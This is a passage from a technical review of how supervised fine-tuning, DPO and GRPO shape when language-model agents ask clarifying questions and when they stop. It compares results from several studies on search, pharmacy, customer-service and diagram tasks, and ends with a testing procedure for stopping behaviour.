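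The final questioner falls between these extremes. Suppose a task needs three questions, every question finds something useful, and the agent's chances of asking and stopping stay constant. At the MuSiQue rates, the SFT model would ask all three questions 65% of the time, and the final questioner 84% of the time. Once it had the evidence, the SFT model would ask an average of 0.05 unnecessary questions, compared with 1.3 for the final questioner. That tradeoff could be good where missing a fact is dangerous, but poor where users are impatient.

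The question-pair rows show results for a different model from the one that entered the final stage. Levy and colleagues trained the model in these rows from another SFT model, with a larger set of examples, and they report no development results for the model that the final stage started from.

A failed training run gives some indirect evidence that the large fall in the stop-when-done rate happened during the final stage. After an interruption, the training program reloaded the weights from the start of that stage but kept counting steps from where it had left off. The model therefore received only about the last tenth of the stage, and its weights moved less than a tenth as far as in a complete run. On the development tasks, it still stopped at more than 85% of its finished decisions.

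The final stage may still be worth having, based on results from the same run. On held-out StrategyQA tasks, the nearly unchanged model was about 20 points less likely than the untrained model to ask a question when the task was unfinished. When the models decided for themselves when to stop, the nearly unchanged model found 9.9 points less of the required evidence. After the final stage, the questioner was only 7 points less likely than the untrained model to ask, and it found about as much evidence with half as many questions.

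On MuSiQue's held-out tasks, the fully trained questioner found 89.5% of the required evidence, compared with 78.3% for the untrained model with the same budget. When each model decided when to stop, the trained questioner found 91.2% with 4.2 questions per task, while the untrained model found 81.6% with 5.9. Coverage fell by 34.7 points when Levy and colleagues replaced the trained questioner's questions with the same number of random questions from other tasks, so the content of the questions mattered.

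The questioner's stop-when-done rate on held-out tasks was between 64% and 92%, depending on the benchmark, well above its rates on development tasks. One reason may be that the development figures pool all decisions, so a conversation with many unnecessary questions counts heavily, whereas the held-out figures are averaged within each task first. On every benchmark, the questioner's rate was 29 to 33 percentage points higher than the untrained model's.

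### Why the agent became reluctant to stop

Levy and colleagues attribute the early stopping after SFT to the states that had no target. The training data for the SFT model in the tables left out 5,030 unfinished states, about a quarter of all states considered. (The 24,538 states mentioned earlier come from the larger set behind the question-pair rows.) Levy and colleagues argue that, without the omitted states, the model could not learn to tell a state where it was stuck from one where it was finished.

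This explanation is plausible but is inferred from what the data contained. One experiment counts against a simpler account, in which SFT had too many stop examples. When Levy and colleagues gave those examples a tenth of their normal weight, the stop-when-done rate on StrategyQA fell from 90.7% to 77.9%, and coverage on held-out tasks was no better than with ordinary SFT. Reducing the weight of the stop examples can't replace the missing examples of asking while stuck.

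The final stage had the opposite imbalance. Its stop contrasts favoured asking, and Levy and colleagues left out 4,876 pairs that a finished state had decided. The remaining pairs therefore trained the questioner to stop less often in unfinished states, but none directly trained it to keep stopping in finished ones. Because all states share the same weights, training on unfinished states can easily change behaviour in finished ones. The model trained on stop contrasts alone is strong evidence of this: it stopped at only 10.1% of its finished MuSiQue decisions, down from 95.1% after SFT.

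Levy and colleagues had the data to train a version that included the 4,876 omitted pairs but didn't do so, so we don't know whether those pairs would have kept the stop-when-done rate high. A wider collection of their data held another 32,683 contrasts derived from need graphs at finished states. They kept these separate because a stop inferred from a graph is weaker evidence than one an agent made.

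The imbalance also can't be the whole explanation. When Levy and colleagues trained the SFT model directly on the same mixture, with the same pairs missing, its stop-when-done rate on MuSiQue fell only from 95.1% to 92.6%. The large drop appeared when the model had first been trained on question pairs. They observe that stop contrasts change stopping only when they dominate the training or when the agent already asks good questions. This describes the results well but doesn't explain why the quality of an agent's questions should affect how readily it learns to keep asking.

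### Supervising the stop directly

On StrategyQA, the final questioner often stopped before finding the piece of evidence needed for the answer. Levy and colleagues tried to correct this with another form of SFT, in which the stop examples depended on that piece of evidence. They compared the resulting model with one trained the same way but without this condition.

The model with the special supervision found the crucial evidence less often, by 9.5 percentage points on MuSiQue, 7.5 on StrategyQA and 29.3 on 2WikiMultiHopQA. It also did worse than the untrained model on all three.

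On 2WikiMultiHopQA, the shortfall was 39.4 points on tasks whose wording already identified the crucial evidence and 20.3 points on tasks where the agent first had to find something else. If the shortfall arose because the agent couldn't yet name that evidence, the first figure should have been the smaller one. Levy and colleagues conclude that the labels targeted the right evidence and that the problem is how the model applies what it learned to new states.

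This experiment used imitation, so it doesn't rule out using DPO to teach the agent to stop. But the result suggests that a more precise label for stopping won't necessarily make stopping more accurate.

### The same pairs from two starting points

The clearest evidence that the order of the stages matters comes from the two models trained on the same mixture of 31,473 pairs. One started from the SFT model, and the other was first trained with DPO on question pairs. The table shows their coverage gains on 200 held-out tasks from each benchmark, measured as in the development tables.

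| Training | MuSiQue | StrategyQA | 2WikiMultiHopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | +8.6 | +2.7* | +5.9 |
| SFT, then question pairs | +11.8 | +6.9 | +7.2 |
| SFT, then the full mixture | +8.0 | +1.3* | +6.3 |
| SFT, then question pairs, then the full mixture | +12.8 | +8.0 | +7.9 |

\* The 95% interval includes zero.

The mixture added essentially nothing to coverage when it was used straight after SFT, even though more than a third of it was question pairs. After a separate stage on question pairs, it gave the highest estimates in the table, but these are only about a point above those for question pairs alone, and Levy and colleagues don't treat that difference as established. Most of the improvement in the questions therefore seems to come from that separate stage, with the final stage mainly making the agent more persistent.

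This favours teaching an agent which questions to ask before teaching it to keep asking. But the better model also had more training, with two rounds of DPO rather than one and more question pairs. Levy and colleagues didn't try stop contrasts first and question pairs second, or give the SFT model two rounds on the mixture. Either test would help separate the effect of order from that of additional training.

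*How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) offers a possible model for a fuller comparison. After SFT, it compares DPO alone, GRPO (a reinforcement-learning method) alone, and the two in both orders, because a single sequence can't separate a stage's own effect from the effects of earlier stages.

The choice of reference model may also contribute. *Beyond Uniform Forgetting* (2026) describes sequential DPO as a process in which each stage uses its starting model as the reference. The penalty then discourages large changes within a stage but doesn't keep the final model close to the original SFT model. If Levy and colleagues followed this practice, their agent could drift further from its SFT stopping behaviour over two stages than over one.

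The starting model also affected results in another study of multi-turn agents. *Dependency-Aware Trajectory Refinement for Efficient Multi-Turn Agent Fine-Tuning* (2026) uses DPO to train agents to prefer shortened runs over the originals. Starting from an SFT model trained on the original runs produced the most efficient agents, but training diverged with one set of preference pairs. Starting from SFT models trained on the shortened runs preserved accuracy better but improved efficiency less.

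### How the final model was chosen

Levy and colleagues had written down three conditions for selecting a model. It had to ask at unfinished decisions at least 3 points more often than the SFT model and stop at at least 85% of finished ones. Its questions had to be no more than 10% longer than the untrained model's, allowing for sampling error. None of their 23 development checkpoints (saved versions of the model) met all three conditions.

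The final questioner met only the condition on asking. Its stop-when-done rates were far below 85%, and its questions averaged 17.5 words on MuSiQue, compared with 13.1 for the untrained model. Longer questions don't explain the gain in evidence coverage. When Levy and colleagues let the untrained model spend as many tokens on its questions as the trained one, its coverage was still 14.9 points lower on MuSiQue and 4.7 points lower on StrategyQA.

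Levy and colleagues kept this training recipe because it met a second criterion, also fixed in advance, which required coverage to rise while both stopping rates stayed acceptable. The run that met this criterion later turned out to have missed most of the final stage, and the complete runs did not maintain the stop-when-done rate that had counted in the recipe's favour. They disclose this, and they set the faulty run aside before looking at the results of the other two. Two further complete runs gave similar coverage gains, and all four were within 1.3 points of one another on each benchmark.

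These runs agree, so the final stage is repeatable, but they all start from the same model and use the same preference pairs. A new SFT model or new pairs might give a different balance between asking and stopping. Levy and colleagues also class all their question-answering comparisons with the trained questioner as exploratory, because none was among their preregistered tests.

Larger models may gain less from the pairs. Levy and colleagues trained a 32-billion-parameter model on the mixture straight after SFT and measured how often it ranked the better question in a pair higher. Its accuracy rose by 3.1 points overall, but by only 0.9 points among questions of similar length, a gain indistinguishable from zero. The 8-billion-parameter model gained 5.9 points on questions of similar length. The test covered only the ranking of questions and did not measure the larger model's stopping behaviour.

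### From search to customer service

Levy and colleagues also placed the questioner in a customer-service agent without training it further. In one task, a customer wants to change the boots in an order to size 8 in the same material. The customer gives a name and ZIP code but can't remember the email address and doesn't provide an order number. The agent with the untrained questioner asked for these details sixteen times and never changed the boots. With the trained questioner, the agent used the name and ZIP code to find the account, then the order, then the right boots.

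The tests covered 25 retail and 17 airline tasks from τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer. Each test continued a recorded conversation from a chosen point, with at most sixteen questions and sixteen lookups. Levy and colleagues used two versions of the questioner's instructions. The first kept the stopping rule from the search experiments. The second told the questioner to stop once it had found the records that the next action required.

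| Questioner | Retail tasks completed, first version | Retail tasks completed, second version |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 13% | 12% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, untrained | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-8B, trained with Q&D | 34% | 32% |

With each version, the trained questioner did better than its untrained counterpart on ten of the 25 retail tasks and worse on none. It also asked 1.3 or 1.4 fewer questions per conversation. On airline tasks, the success rate rose by 6.9 and 6.4 points, but the trained questioner did not clearly differ from GPT-OSS-120B.

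Part of the retail gain probably came from the model repeating questions less. After training, the share of questions that exactly repeated an earlier one fell by 61 percentage points, so most of the untrained model's questions must have been repeats. The untrained model is therefore a weak baseline, and the comparison with GPT-OSS-120B tells us more about how useful the training is.

The questioner addressed its questions to the store's records, so fewer questions didn't necessarily mean less work for the customer. The customer's burden was the number of follow-up turns, which Levy and colleagues had declared as their main measure. The trained questioner reduced these turns by about 0.7 per retail conversation compared with the untrained Qwen3-8B, but the interval included zero. Compared with GPT-OSS-120B, it reduced them by 1.6 and 1.8 with the two versions, and both differences were clear.

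These experiments show that improvements in questioning can carry over to a new kind of task, but they provide much less evidence about stopping. The customer-service tasks have no need graph, so there is no stop-when-done rate to compare with the one from the search tasks. The customers were also all simulated, and a real customer might hang up before the agent had used its sixteen questions.

### Another skill that SFT taught only in part

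In *StateWise*, Varshney and Yadav (2026) found a similar gap after SFT in models' ability to follow instructions that the user changes during a conversation. For example, a user might ask for a summary in bullet points, set a limit of a hundred words, and then say that the bullets are no longer needed. The assistant should drop the bullets and keep to the limit. Varshney and Yadav call it a *relapse* when a model keeps following an instruction the user has withdrawn.

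The pipeline began with two stages of SFT on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The model first learned to list the current and withdrawn instructions and to write replies that fit the list. It then trained on its own outputs, after a program removed every output with a wrong list, a broken instruction or a relapse. The third stage was DPO with $\beta=0.1$, using 931 pairs and only 59 updates. In about 70% of the pairs, the rejected reply was a relapse. In the rest, it broke an instruction still in force.

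The table gives the results on 300 scripted test conversations. A conversation counts as fully correct if every reply follows all the current instructions and none of the withdrawn ones that the program could reliably check.

| Training | Withdrawn instructions still followed | Current instructions followed | Conversations fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 79.9% | 29.0% |
| Two stages of SFT | 24.6% | 85.3% | 32.7% |
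| SFT, then DPO | 9.4% | 83.4% | 37.0% |

SFT made the model better at obeying instructions in general, including withdrawn ones it should have dropped. The model still kept track of which instructions applied, and on conversations like those in training, it listed the current and withdrawn ones perfectly on 92% of turns. DPO left this ability nearly unchanged but taught the model to act on the list.

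The pattern was only partly the same in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. SFT didn't increase its relapses, which went from 23.0% to 22.0%, but DPO still cut them to 14.4%. The training also lowered the Llama model's score on IFEval, a general test of following instructions, from 72.5% to 66.0%. Nearly all of that drop occurred during SFT.

In both pipelines, a filter removed a particular mistake from the SFT data, and the preference pairs then showed the model that mistake as the worse option. For Levy and colleagues' agent, the mistake was stopping when it was stuck. For Varshney and Yadav's model, it was obeying a withdrawn instruction.

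The effect also depended on which mistake the pairs targeted. When Varshney and Yadav used only pairs about current instructions, relapses rose from 24.6% to 28.4%. With only pairs about withdrawn instructions, relapses fell to 14.2%, but the model became slightly worse at following current instructions. Using both kinds reduced relapses to 9.4% with no clear loss on current instructions. Levy and colleagues' final mixture had no equivalent pairs to protect stopping in finished states. The StateWise result gives some reason to expect that adding them would help, although following formatting instructions is very different from deciding when to end a conversation.

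## When preference training does worse than its alternatives

DPO did worse than SFT on most measures when Wei and colleagues compared the two on pharmacists' conversations with customers. Their own method, Learn-to-Ask, uses reinforcement learning and did better than either. They conclude that a single binary preference is not enough to teach an agent both what to ask and when to stop. Their experiment can't establish that, mainly because of the pairs they gave DPO.

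### Scoring a question by what the pharmacist went on to learn

The data are 2,000 real dialogues, 1,600 for training and 400 for testing. For each turn, a language model lists the facts the pharmacist had yet to obtain, and an empty list means the agent should stop.

Learn-to-Ask also uses this list to grade questions. A question directly about a listed fact scores 1, a relevant but imprecise question scores 0.5, and an irrelevant one scores 0. The question can be about any listed fact, so the agent can ask the man with a cold about his cough before his fever even if the pharmacist asked about the fever first.

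The reward for one output is

$$R=d\,(1+k\,u)+f.$$

Here $d$ is 1 if the decision to continue or stop was right and 0 if it was wrong, $u$ is the question's score, and $k$ sets how much that score counts. The format score $f$ is 0 if the decision was wrong. Otherwise, it is 1 for exactly one question or a clean stop, 0.5 for two questions, and 0 for anything else. Without the format score, the agent could ask several questions at once to raise its chance of matching a listed fact.

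Wei and colleagues' reported averages fit $k=2$, with a correct stop earning the full question score. AgentJet's tutorial version of the method, *example learning to ask*, also gives a correct stop the full score.

If the agent asks "Is your cough dry?" and the pharmacist in that dialogue went on to find this out, the reward is $1\times(1+2\times1)+1=4$. If the pharmacist had nothing left to learn, the same question earns $0\times(1+2u)+0=0$, however well the agent words it, and stopping would have earned 4. An irrelevant question asked while the pharmacist still had something to learn earns 2, so any question earns more than stopping too soon.

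### How GRPO uses the scores

Wei and colleagues train the agent on this reward with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The policy produces several outputs in the same state, five in their experiments, and training compares each one's reward with the group's average. The *advantage* of output $i$ in a group of $G$ is

$$A_i=\frac{R_i-\operatorname{mean}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}{\operatorname{std}(R_1,\dots,R_G)}.$$

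Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one. Suppose the man's temperature and cough are still unknown, and the policy produces these five outputs.

| Output | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|
| "What is your temperature?" | 4 | +1.38 |
| "How are you feeling now?" | 3 | +0.75 |
| "What do you do for a living?" | 2 | +0.13 |
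| Stop | 0 | −1.13 |
| Stop | 0 | −1.13 |

One group therefore contains information about both skills. The question about work gains slightly because it was better than stopping. If the group had only the first and third outputs, their advantages would be +1 and −1, a gap of 2 instead of 1.25. *When Are Two RLHF Objectives the Same?* (2025) uses a similar example to prove that GRPO is not equivalent to DPO, where the other outputs in a group don't affect how a pair counts.

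GRPO also limits each update. For each output, or in most versions each token, it maximises

$$\min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \operatorname{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr),$$

where $\rho_i$ is the current probability divided by the probability when the policy produced the output. With $\epsilon=0.2$, a good output earns no further credit once its probability has risen by 20%. *A Survey on Post-training of Large Language Models* (2025) traces the method to DeepSeek's work on mathematical reasoning. It is a variant of proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which needs a second trained model to estimate how good an output is. GRPO uses the group's average instead, which saves a lot of computation.

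Learn-to-Ask doesn't need a simulated user to answer the agent's questions, because it can score each question against the recorded dialogue. It does need a model to grade the questions.

### Results on the pharmacists' conversations

The table gives the test results for Qwen2.5-Instruct models of two sizes. All scores run from 0 to 1. "Precisely targeted" is the share of questions that scored 1.

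| Model and training | Continues when it should | Stops when it should | Average question score | Precisely targeted | Format score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, untrained | 0.98 | 0.16 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.63 |
| 7B, SFT | 0.94 | 0.74 | 0.40 | 0.08 | 0.57 |
| 7B, DPO | 0.94 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| 7B, GRPO | 0.94 | 0.93 | 0.67 | 0.41 | 0.92 |
| 32B, untrained | 0.92 | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.67 |
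| 32B, SFT | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.43 | 0.11 | 0.69 |
| 32B, DPO | 0.52 | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.04 | 0.18 |
| 32B, GRPO | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.37 | 0.88 |

At 7B, GRPO tripled the share of precisely targeted questions, while SFT and DPO both reduced it. GRPO also raised correct stops far above SFT's 0.74 at 7B, but the two methods were nearly equal at 32B.

After DPO, the 7B model usually kept asking questions after it should have stopped, while the 32B model stopped at nearly half of the turns where it should have continued, which would leave many customers with advice based on too little information.

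The 32B model's question score may be low partly because it includes these early stops. Wei and colleagues define the score over turns where the model correctly continued, but the total reward they report for this model adds up only if wrong stops count as questions scoring 0. In that case, the questions it did ask averaged about 0.44, slightly better than after SFT.

The tests also favour GRPO because it trained directly on the scores they measure. SFT and DPO trained on the pharmacists' replies, which do not necessarily score well. In the abstract of the ICML conference version, Wei and colleagues claim gains on several datasets. They have also deployed a Learn-to-Ask model, but neither the abstract nor their account of the deployment includes a comparison with DPO.

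### What the DPO pairs left out

In each pair, the preferred output was the pharmacist's reply, and the rejected one was a reply that a language model wrote to be irrelevant to the conversation. An agent can satisfy such pairs by staying on the subject. If the man's temperature is unknown, the preferred output might be "What is your temperature?" and the rejected one an unrelated remark. That pair doesn't compare asking the question with ending the conversation, so it doesn't discourage the agent from stopping too soon.

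In finished states, the pairs have the opposite gap. They may rank stopping above an irrelevant remark, but they don't rank it above a plausible extra question, which is the untrained 7B model's most common mistake. In the appendix, the preferred output is also always the pharmacist's next reply, whatever the stop label. If a pharmacist asked one question too many, that question would be the preferred output in training but an error in the test.

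Chen and colleagues found a similar failure when their pairs didn't contrast asking with answering, and DPO beat SFT once the pairs did. The pharmacy experiment's poor results are therefore expected, given the pairs it used. They don't show how DPO would perform with pairs that compare questions and pairs that contrast stopping with continuing.

It is also unclear whether DPO started from the SFT model or the untrained 7B model, because Wei and colleagues don't say in the paper or its appendices. DPO raised correct stops from 0.16 to 0.36 if it started from the untrained model, but lowered them from 0.74 to 0.36 if it started from the SFT model. The choice would also have changed the reference model.

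GRPO also had the advantage of learning from the policy's own outputs. *Bridging Offline and Online Reinforcement Learning for LLMs* (2025) notes that GRPO requires samples from the current policy, whereas DPO can use outputs prepared in advance. It adds that repeating DPO with fresh samples often improves on a single offline round. The pharmacy experiment therefore changed both the training method and the source of the outputs.

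All the methods used the same learning rate, batch size and number of epochs. This keeps the comparison simple, but the same settings may suit GRPO and not DPO. *Evaluating GRPO and DPO for Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* (2025) reports a related limitation, that its uniform settings may not have been optimal for every model size.

### Format failures

DPO's format scores of 0.19 and 0.18 make its other results harder to interpret. Wei and colleagues gave the SFT and DPO models a shorter instruction than they gave the GRPO model. It included how to stop but not the rule to ask exactly one question, although the models were scored on that rule.

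The shorter instruction can't be the whole explanation. A version of Learn-to-Ask trained without the question score used the same instruction and reached a format score of 0.92, because its reward still included format. SFT and DPO had only the pharmacists' replies to learn from, and SFT's scores of 0.57 and 0.69 suggest that those replies often broke the rule.

DPO's outputs were malformed even when its decisions were right. On its correct decisions, the 7B DPO model averaged about 0.24 for format, compared with 0.98 for the GRPO model. Wrong decisions score 0 for format, so bad decisions also lower a model's overall format score.

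The 32B DPO model also made format errors when it stopped correctly. The reported accuracies imply that about 27% of test turns called for stopping, and the model stopped at 87% of them. If all those stops had been correctly formatted, they alone would have given it a format score of 0.24. Its score over all turns was 0.18, so some of the correct stops must have come with extra text. If an output contains both a question and the stop marker, whether it counts as a stop depends on how the test parses it, and some of the apparent early stops may have been outputs of this kind.

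### Removing each reward

Wei and colleagues also trained versions of Learn-to-Ask without parts of the reward. Each cell gives the result for the 7B model, then the 32B model.

| Reward | Stops when it should | Continues when it should | Precisely targeted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.93 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.93 | 0.41 / 0.37 |
| No stopping reward | 0.02 / 0.33 | 1.00 / 0.97 | 0.34 / 0.26 |
| No question reward | 0.87 / 0.91 | 0.96 / 0.95 | 0.19 / 0.19 |
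| Parts added, not multiplied | 0.95 / 0.88 | 0.92 / 0.94 | 0.38 / 0.37 |

Each skill was worse without its reward. But in the first test, the model also trained only on turns where the agent should continue, and its instruction didn't mention stopping, so it could hardly learn when to stop. The second test is cleaner because it kept all the turns, and it shows that rewarding the right decision does little to improve the questions.

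Multiplying the two scores was meant to stop the agent from earning credit for a good question at the wrong time. Adding them worked almost as well, probably because the labels already prevent this. When the agent should stop, the list of missing facts is empty, so no question can match an item on it. A grader that follows its instructions will therefore give every question 0, and the agent will earn no credit for the question even if the scores are added.

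### Can a binary preference teach both skills?

Learn-to-Ask itself used two reward values to teach stopping. In a finished state, a clean stop earns 4 and any question earns 0. The advantage calculation keeps only the difference between right and wrong. *When Right Meets Wrong* (2026) shows that GRPO with binary rewards amounts to contrasting all the good outputs in a group with all the bad ones. A binary reward can therefore teach stopping if the policy produces both stops and questions and training compares the two.

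Wei and colleagues also argue that preference pairs can't separate good questions from excellent ones as finely as a graded score can. A single pair can't show how much better one question is than the other, but several pairs can rank "What is your temperature?" first, "How are you feeling now?" second and a question about the man's job third. Trainers could have built such pairs from the scores that GRPO used.

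Their other objection is that pharmacists ask questions in different orders. One asks about fever first and another about a cough, so pairs taken from their dialogues could contradict each other. This can't have caused the failure here, since the rejected replies were irrelevant, rather than good alternative questions. In principle, evenly divided labels wouldn't do much harm either, because at the optimum they leave the reference model's preference unchanged. Forking the conversation also avoids the problem, since equally useful questions tie.

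### The same scored questions for every method

*Closing the Expression Gap in LLM Instructions via Socratic Questioning* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to a fair comparison. Its agent, Nous, helps a user specify a scientific diagram by asking about its layout, colours, components and connections. A simulated user answers the questions based on a real diagram.

The reward measures how much uncertainty an answer removes. The agent starts with the frequency of each feature in a collection of 1,000 diagrams. If an answer settles a set $S$ of features, the reward is the sum of their entropies:

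$$r=\sum_{i\in S}H_i,\qquad H_i=-\sum_v p_i(v)\log_2 p_i(v).$$

Here $p_i(v)$ is the probability that feature $i$ has the value $v$. If four layouts are equally common, learning the layout gives a reward of 2 bits. If nine diagrams in ten use one colour scheme and the rest use another, learning the colours gives only 0.47 bits. The reward includes no penalty for asking a question and is never negative, so it favours informative questions but doesn't define when to stop.

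Sun and colleagues had several models propose questions in each state and scored every question by the answer it received. SFT used only the highest-scoring question, and DPO paired it with the lowest-scoring one. Offline GRPO used all the scored questions for each state. Online GRPO began with SFT and then generated new questions throughout training. All versions were based on Qwen3-8B and tested on 100 new diagrams.

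| Training | Turns per conversation | Bits after 5 turns | Bits after 10 turns | Total bits | Training hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.1 | 78.1 | 90.5 | 94.3 | 13 |
| DPO | 21.5 | 65.8 | 90.7 | 111.3 | 15 |
| Offline GRPO | 20.3 | 66.6 | 99.1 | 120.5 | 28.5 |
| Online GRPO | 22.0 | 59.4 | 88.4 | 115.8 | 93 |

With pairs built from the reward, DPO clearly improved on SFT, but only in long conversations. SFT was well ahead after five turns and level with DPO after ten. SFT then continued for about seven more turns but learned less than 4 bits, while DPO learned another 20 bits before it finished. If users will answer only five questions, SFT is the best of the four.

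Offline GRPO learned about 9 bits more than DPO, in slightly fewer turns. It took nearly twice as long to train, according to Sun and colleagues' figures, though they describe its training requirements as "only marginally higher" than DPO's. Online GRPO took more than six times as long to train as DPO and learned less than the offline version.

The extra information had a less consistent effect on the finished diagrams. With one image generator, the offline GRPO agent's diagrams won 68% of comparisons with the other agents' diagrams when humans judged them, against 59% for DPO and 49% for SFT. With a second generator, the figures were 61%, 57% and 38%. A GPT-5 judge of the second generator's images preferred offline GRPO in 55% of comparisons and DPO in 54%.

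DPO may do worse partly because it uses less of the data. Sun and colleagues print one group of eight questions, of which DPO would use only the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring. The scores are also noisy. Five of the eight questions ask, in nearly the same words, what scientific concept the diagram should illustrate, yet their rewards range from 6.8 to 16.8. Using only the two extremes gives lucky and unlucky scores a lot of influence, whereas GRPO spreads the influence over the group.

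The choice of reward had a larger effect than the choice between DPO and GRPO. When Sun and colleagues trained the offline GRPO agent to settle as many features as possible, regardless of their entropy, it gathered only 97.1 bits. It finished in 13.6 turns, but human judges preferred its diagrams in 28% of comparisons.

These results measure stopping less directly than the pharmacy experiment does. A conversation ends when the agent writes its final description of the diagram, and every version was trained to do this in a last stage of SFT. Differences in the number of turns therefore reflect that stage as well as the method used before it. There is also no stop-when-done rate to show whether longer conversations reflect thoroughness or late stopping.

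### What each method is worth

Where good example decisions exist, SFT takes the fewest resources to teach stopping, and with the 32B pharmacy model it did as well as GRPO. Its weakness in both studies was the questions the agents asked. SFT made them less precise in the pharmacy study, and in the diagram task they produced little information after the tenth turn.

DPO is worth adding when trainers already have comparisons that match the agent's likely mistakes. In the diagram experiment, it took only two more hours than SFT. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends DPO for trainers who have preference pairs but limited computing power. Pairs that match an expert reply with an irrelevant one are easy to produce, but the pharmacy results suggest they aren't worth training on.

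GRPO makes sense when a program or model can score every new output reliably. The pharmacy run had 385 updates with 64 states in each and five outputs per state, so a 32-billion-parameter model had to score about 123,000 outputs. In reinforcement learning, faults in the reward also shape the policy's behaviour. Liu and colleagues' version of CaRT, whose reward didn't penalise extra questions, tended to ask more of them.

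GRPO can also fail because the policy never tries the right action. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) notes that a group in which every output fails contributes nothing to the update. The untrained 7B pharmacy model stopped at 16% of finished turns. If it had a 16% chance of stopping at each one, 42% of groups of five outputs would contain no stop. If the chance were 2%, 90% of groups would contain none. Preference pairs avoid this problem because trainers can write the stop into them.

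*Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (2026) reports a case that fits this explanation. It compares nine ways of training models to base their answers on a supplied text. The starting model rarely gave the wanted answer, and DPO produced the largest gains while GRPO produced only small ones. For an agent that almost never ends a conversation, SFT before GRPO should help for the same reason.

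*Offline RL by Reward-Weighted Fine-Tuning for Conversation Optimization* (Mukherjee, Lai and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method between SFT and reinforcement learning that trains on recorded conversations much as SFT does, but gives more weight to those with higher rewards. This suits trainers who have scores for past conversations but lack the resources to generate and grade new ones.

Learn-to-Ask's scores would allow a better test of DPO with little extra work. Trainers could start from the SFT model, sample five outputs in each state, and pair the highest-reward output with the lowest. The preferred output would often be a precise question rather than an early stop in unfinished states, and a stop rather than an unnecessary question in finished ones. If every model also received the same instruction, the remaining difference between DPO and GRPO would come much more from the training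 method.

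## Testing the stopping point and adjusting it after training

An agent can score well without stopping for the right reason, whichever method trained it. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (Zhang, Wan and colleagues, 2026) points out that agents can succeed equally often whether they count steps, wait for the deadline or respond to the evidence. The difference shows only when conditions change, so a test of stopping has to change them. If the test shows that the agent asks good questions and only its timing is wrong, developers can often correct the timing without retraining the model.

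### A test procedure

Testing starts before training, when developers divide the tasks by type. An agent trained on conversations about colds may have learned how long such conversations usually last, so testing it on more of them is a weak test. Developers should instead hold out whole types, such as every skin complaint, and use different types for choosing a checkpoint and for the final test. They should also set the acceptable stopping rates in advance. Levy and colleagues did this, and none of their 23 checkpoints met the conditions.

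Each test exposes a different fault.

| Test | Fault it exposes |
|---|---|
| Held-out task types | A stopping rule that works only on familiar tasks |
| Stop-when-done rate | Stopping too late |
| Ask-when-not-done rate | Stopping too early |
| Comparison at equal spend | Poor questions |
| Comparison at own stop | Too little evidence, or too many questions, when the agent chooses to stop |
| Separate count of forced stops | Failing to choose a stopping point at all |
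| Doubled question limit | Stopping because the limit is near |
| Fixed-length baseline | Counting questions and ignoring the answers |

Doubling the action limit can reveal an agent that chooses to stop just before the limit, which counting forced stops separately does not. Zhang and colleagues told search agents that they had eight actions, then made every search fail. The agents with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave 51–79% of their answers on the last action. When the limit was sixteen, they shifted their answers to the sixteenth action and made about twice as many searches, without succeeding more often.

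The fixed-length baseline, the kind of rule CaRT was compared against, always stops after the agent's average number of questions. If the average is 3.4, it stops after three questions in a random 60% of conversations and after four in the rest. Suppose half the test tasks need one question and half need five. An agent that stops as soon as it has enough information will average three questions and complete every task, while the baseline will stop after three each time and complete only half. An agent that always stops after three questions will do no better than the baseline.

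The baseline should use the agent's own questions, so that only the timing differs. Developers can get these questions by disabling the stop action and letting the agent run to the limit. This comparison slightly favours the agent, because its questions may be unusually poor after the point where it would have stopped. Running every stopping rule on the same recorded conversations, as in the CaRT experiments, avoids this bias but no longer tests the agent's own questions.

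A more direct check compares decisions made after the same number of questions. After the fourth question, for example, the agent should stop more often when it has all the required evidence than when some is missing. If it stops equally often in both cases, it is probably just counting questions. Zhang and colleagues similarly test agents whose searches fail by comparing, at the same step, runs in which every result was useless with runs in which an earlier result had been useful.

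### Stopping too early or asking poorly

When an agent stops without the required evidence, it may have stopped too soon or wasted its questions. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) introduces 5,251 problems that help to separate these faults. The problems cover mathematics, logic, gene regulation, clinical guidelines and the game of twenty questions. Except in the game, the researchers know exactly which facts are missing and how many the model needs.

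Huang and colleagues mainly measure *final sufficiency*, which is whether the facts the model has collected leave only one possible answer. They don't count the model's own answer because a model can often guess correctly. On MediQ, the patient simulator used in the earlier tests of question attributes, a 30-billion-parameter model chose the right answer 58–69% of the time without asking anything. To prevent such guessing, they give each problem several versions with the same opening facts and different hidden answers.

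The models nearly always recognised that something was missing. In the logic problems, they judged only 0.6% of incomplete problems to be complete. But they underestimated how much was missing. When the answer depended on two missing facts, they guessed too low about four times as often as too high. They also often stopped before they had enough information, although their instructions said that the opening facts were insufficient and that they had to ask questions. The instructions also told them to reach an answer with as few questions as possible, which may have encouraged early stops.

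Wei and colleagues and Levy and colleagues found the opposite in untrained models, which kept asking questions after they had enough information. The models, tasks and instructions all differed, so developers can't assume an untrained model will stop too early or too late.

Huang and colleagues also found that models chose questions poorly. When asked for the smallest set of facts that would settle a logic problem, no model named the exact set on more than 40% of problems with two missing facts, or 20% with three. Telling them how many facts were missing helped only modestly. In the clinical problems, asking in the wrong order lowered accuracy even when the model eventually asked for everything it needed.

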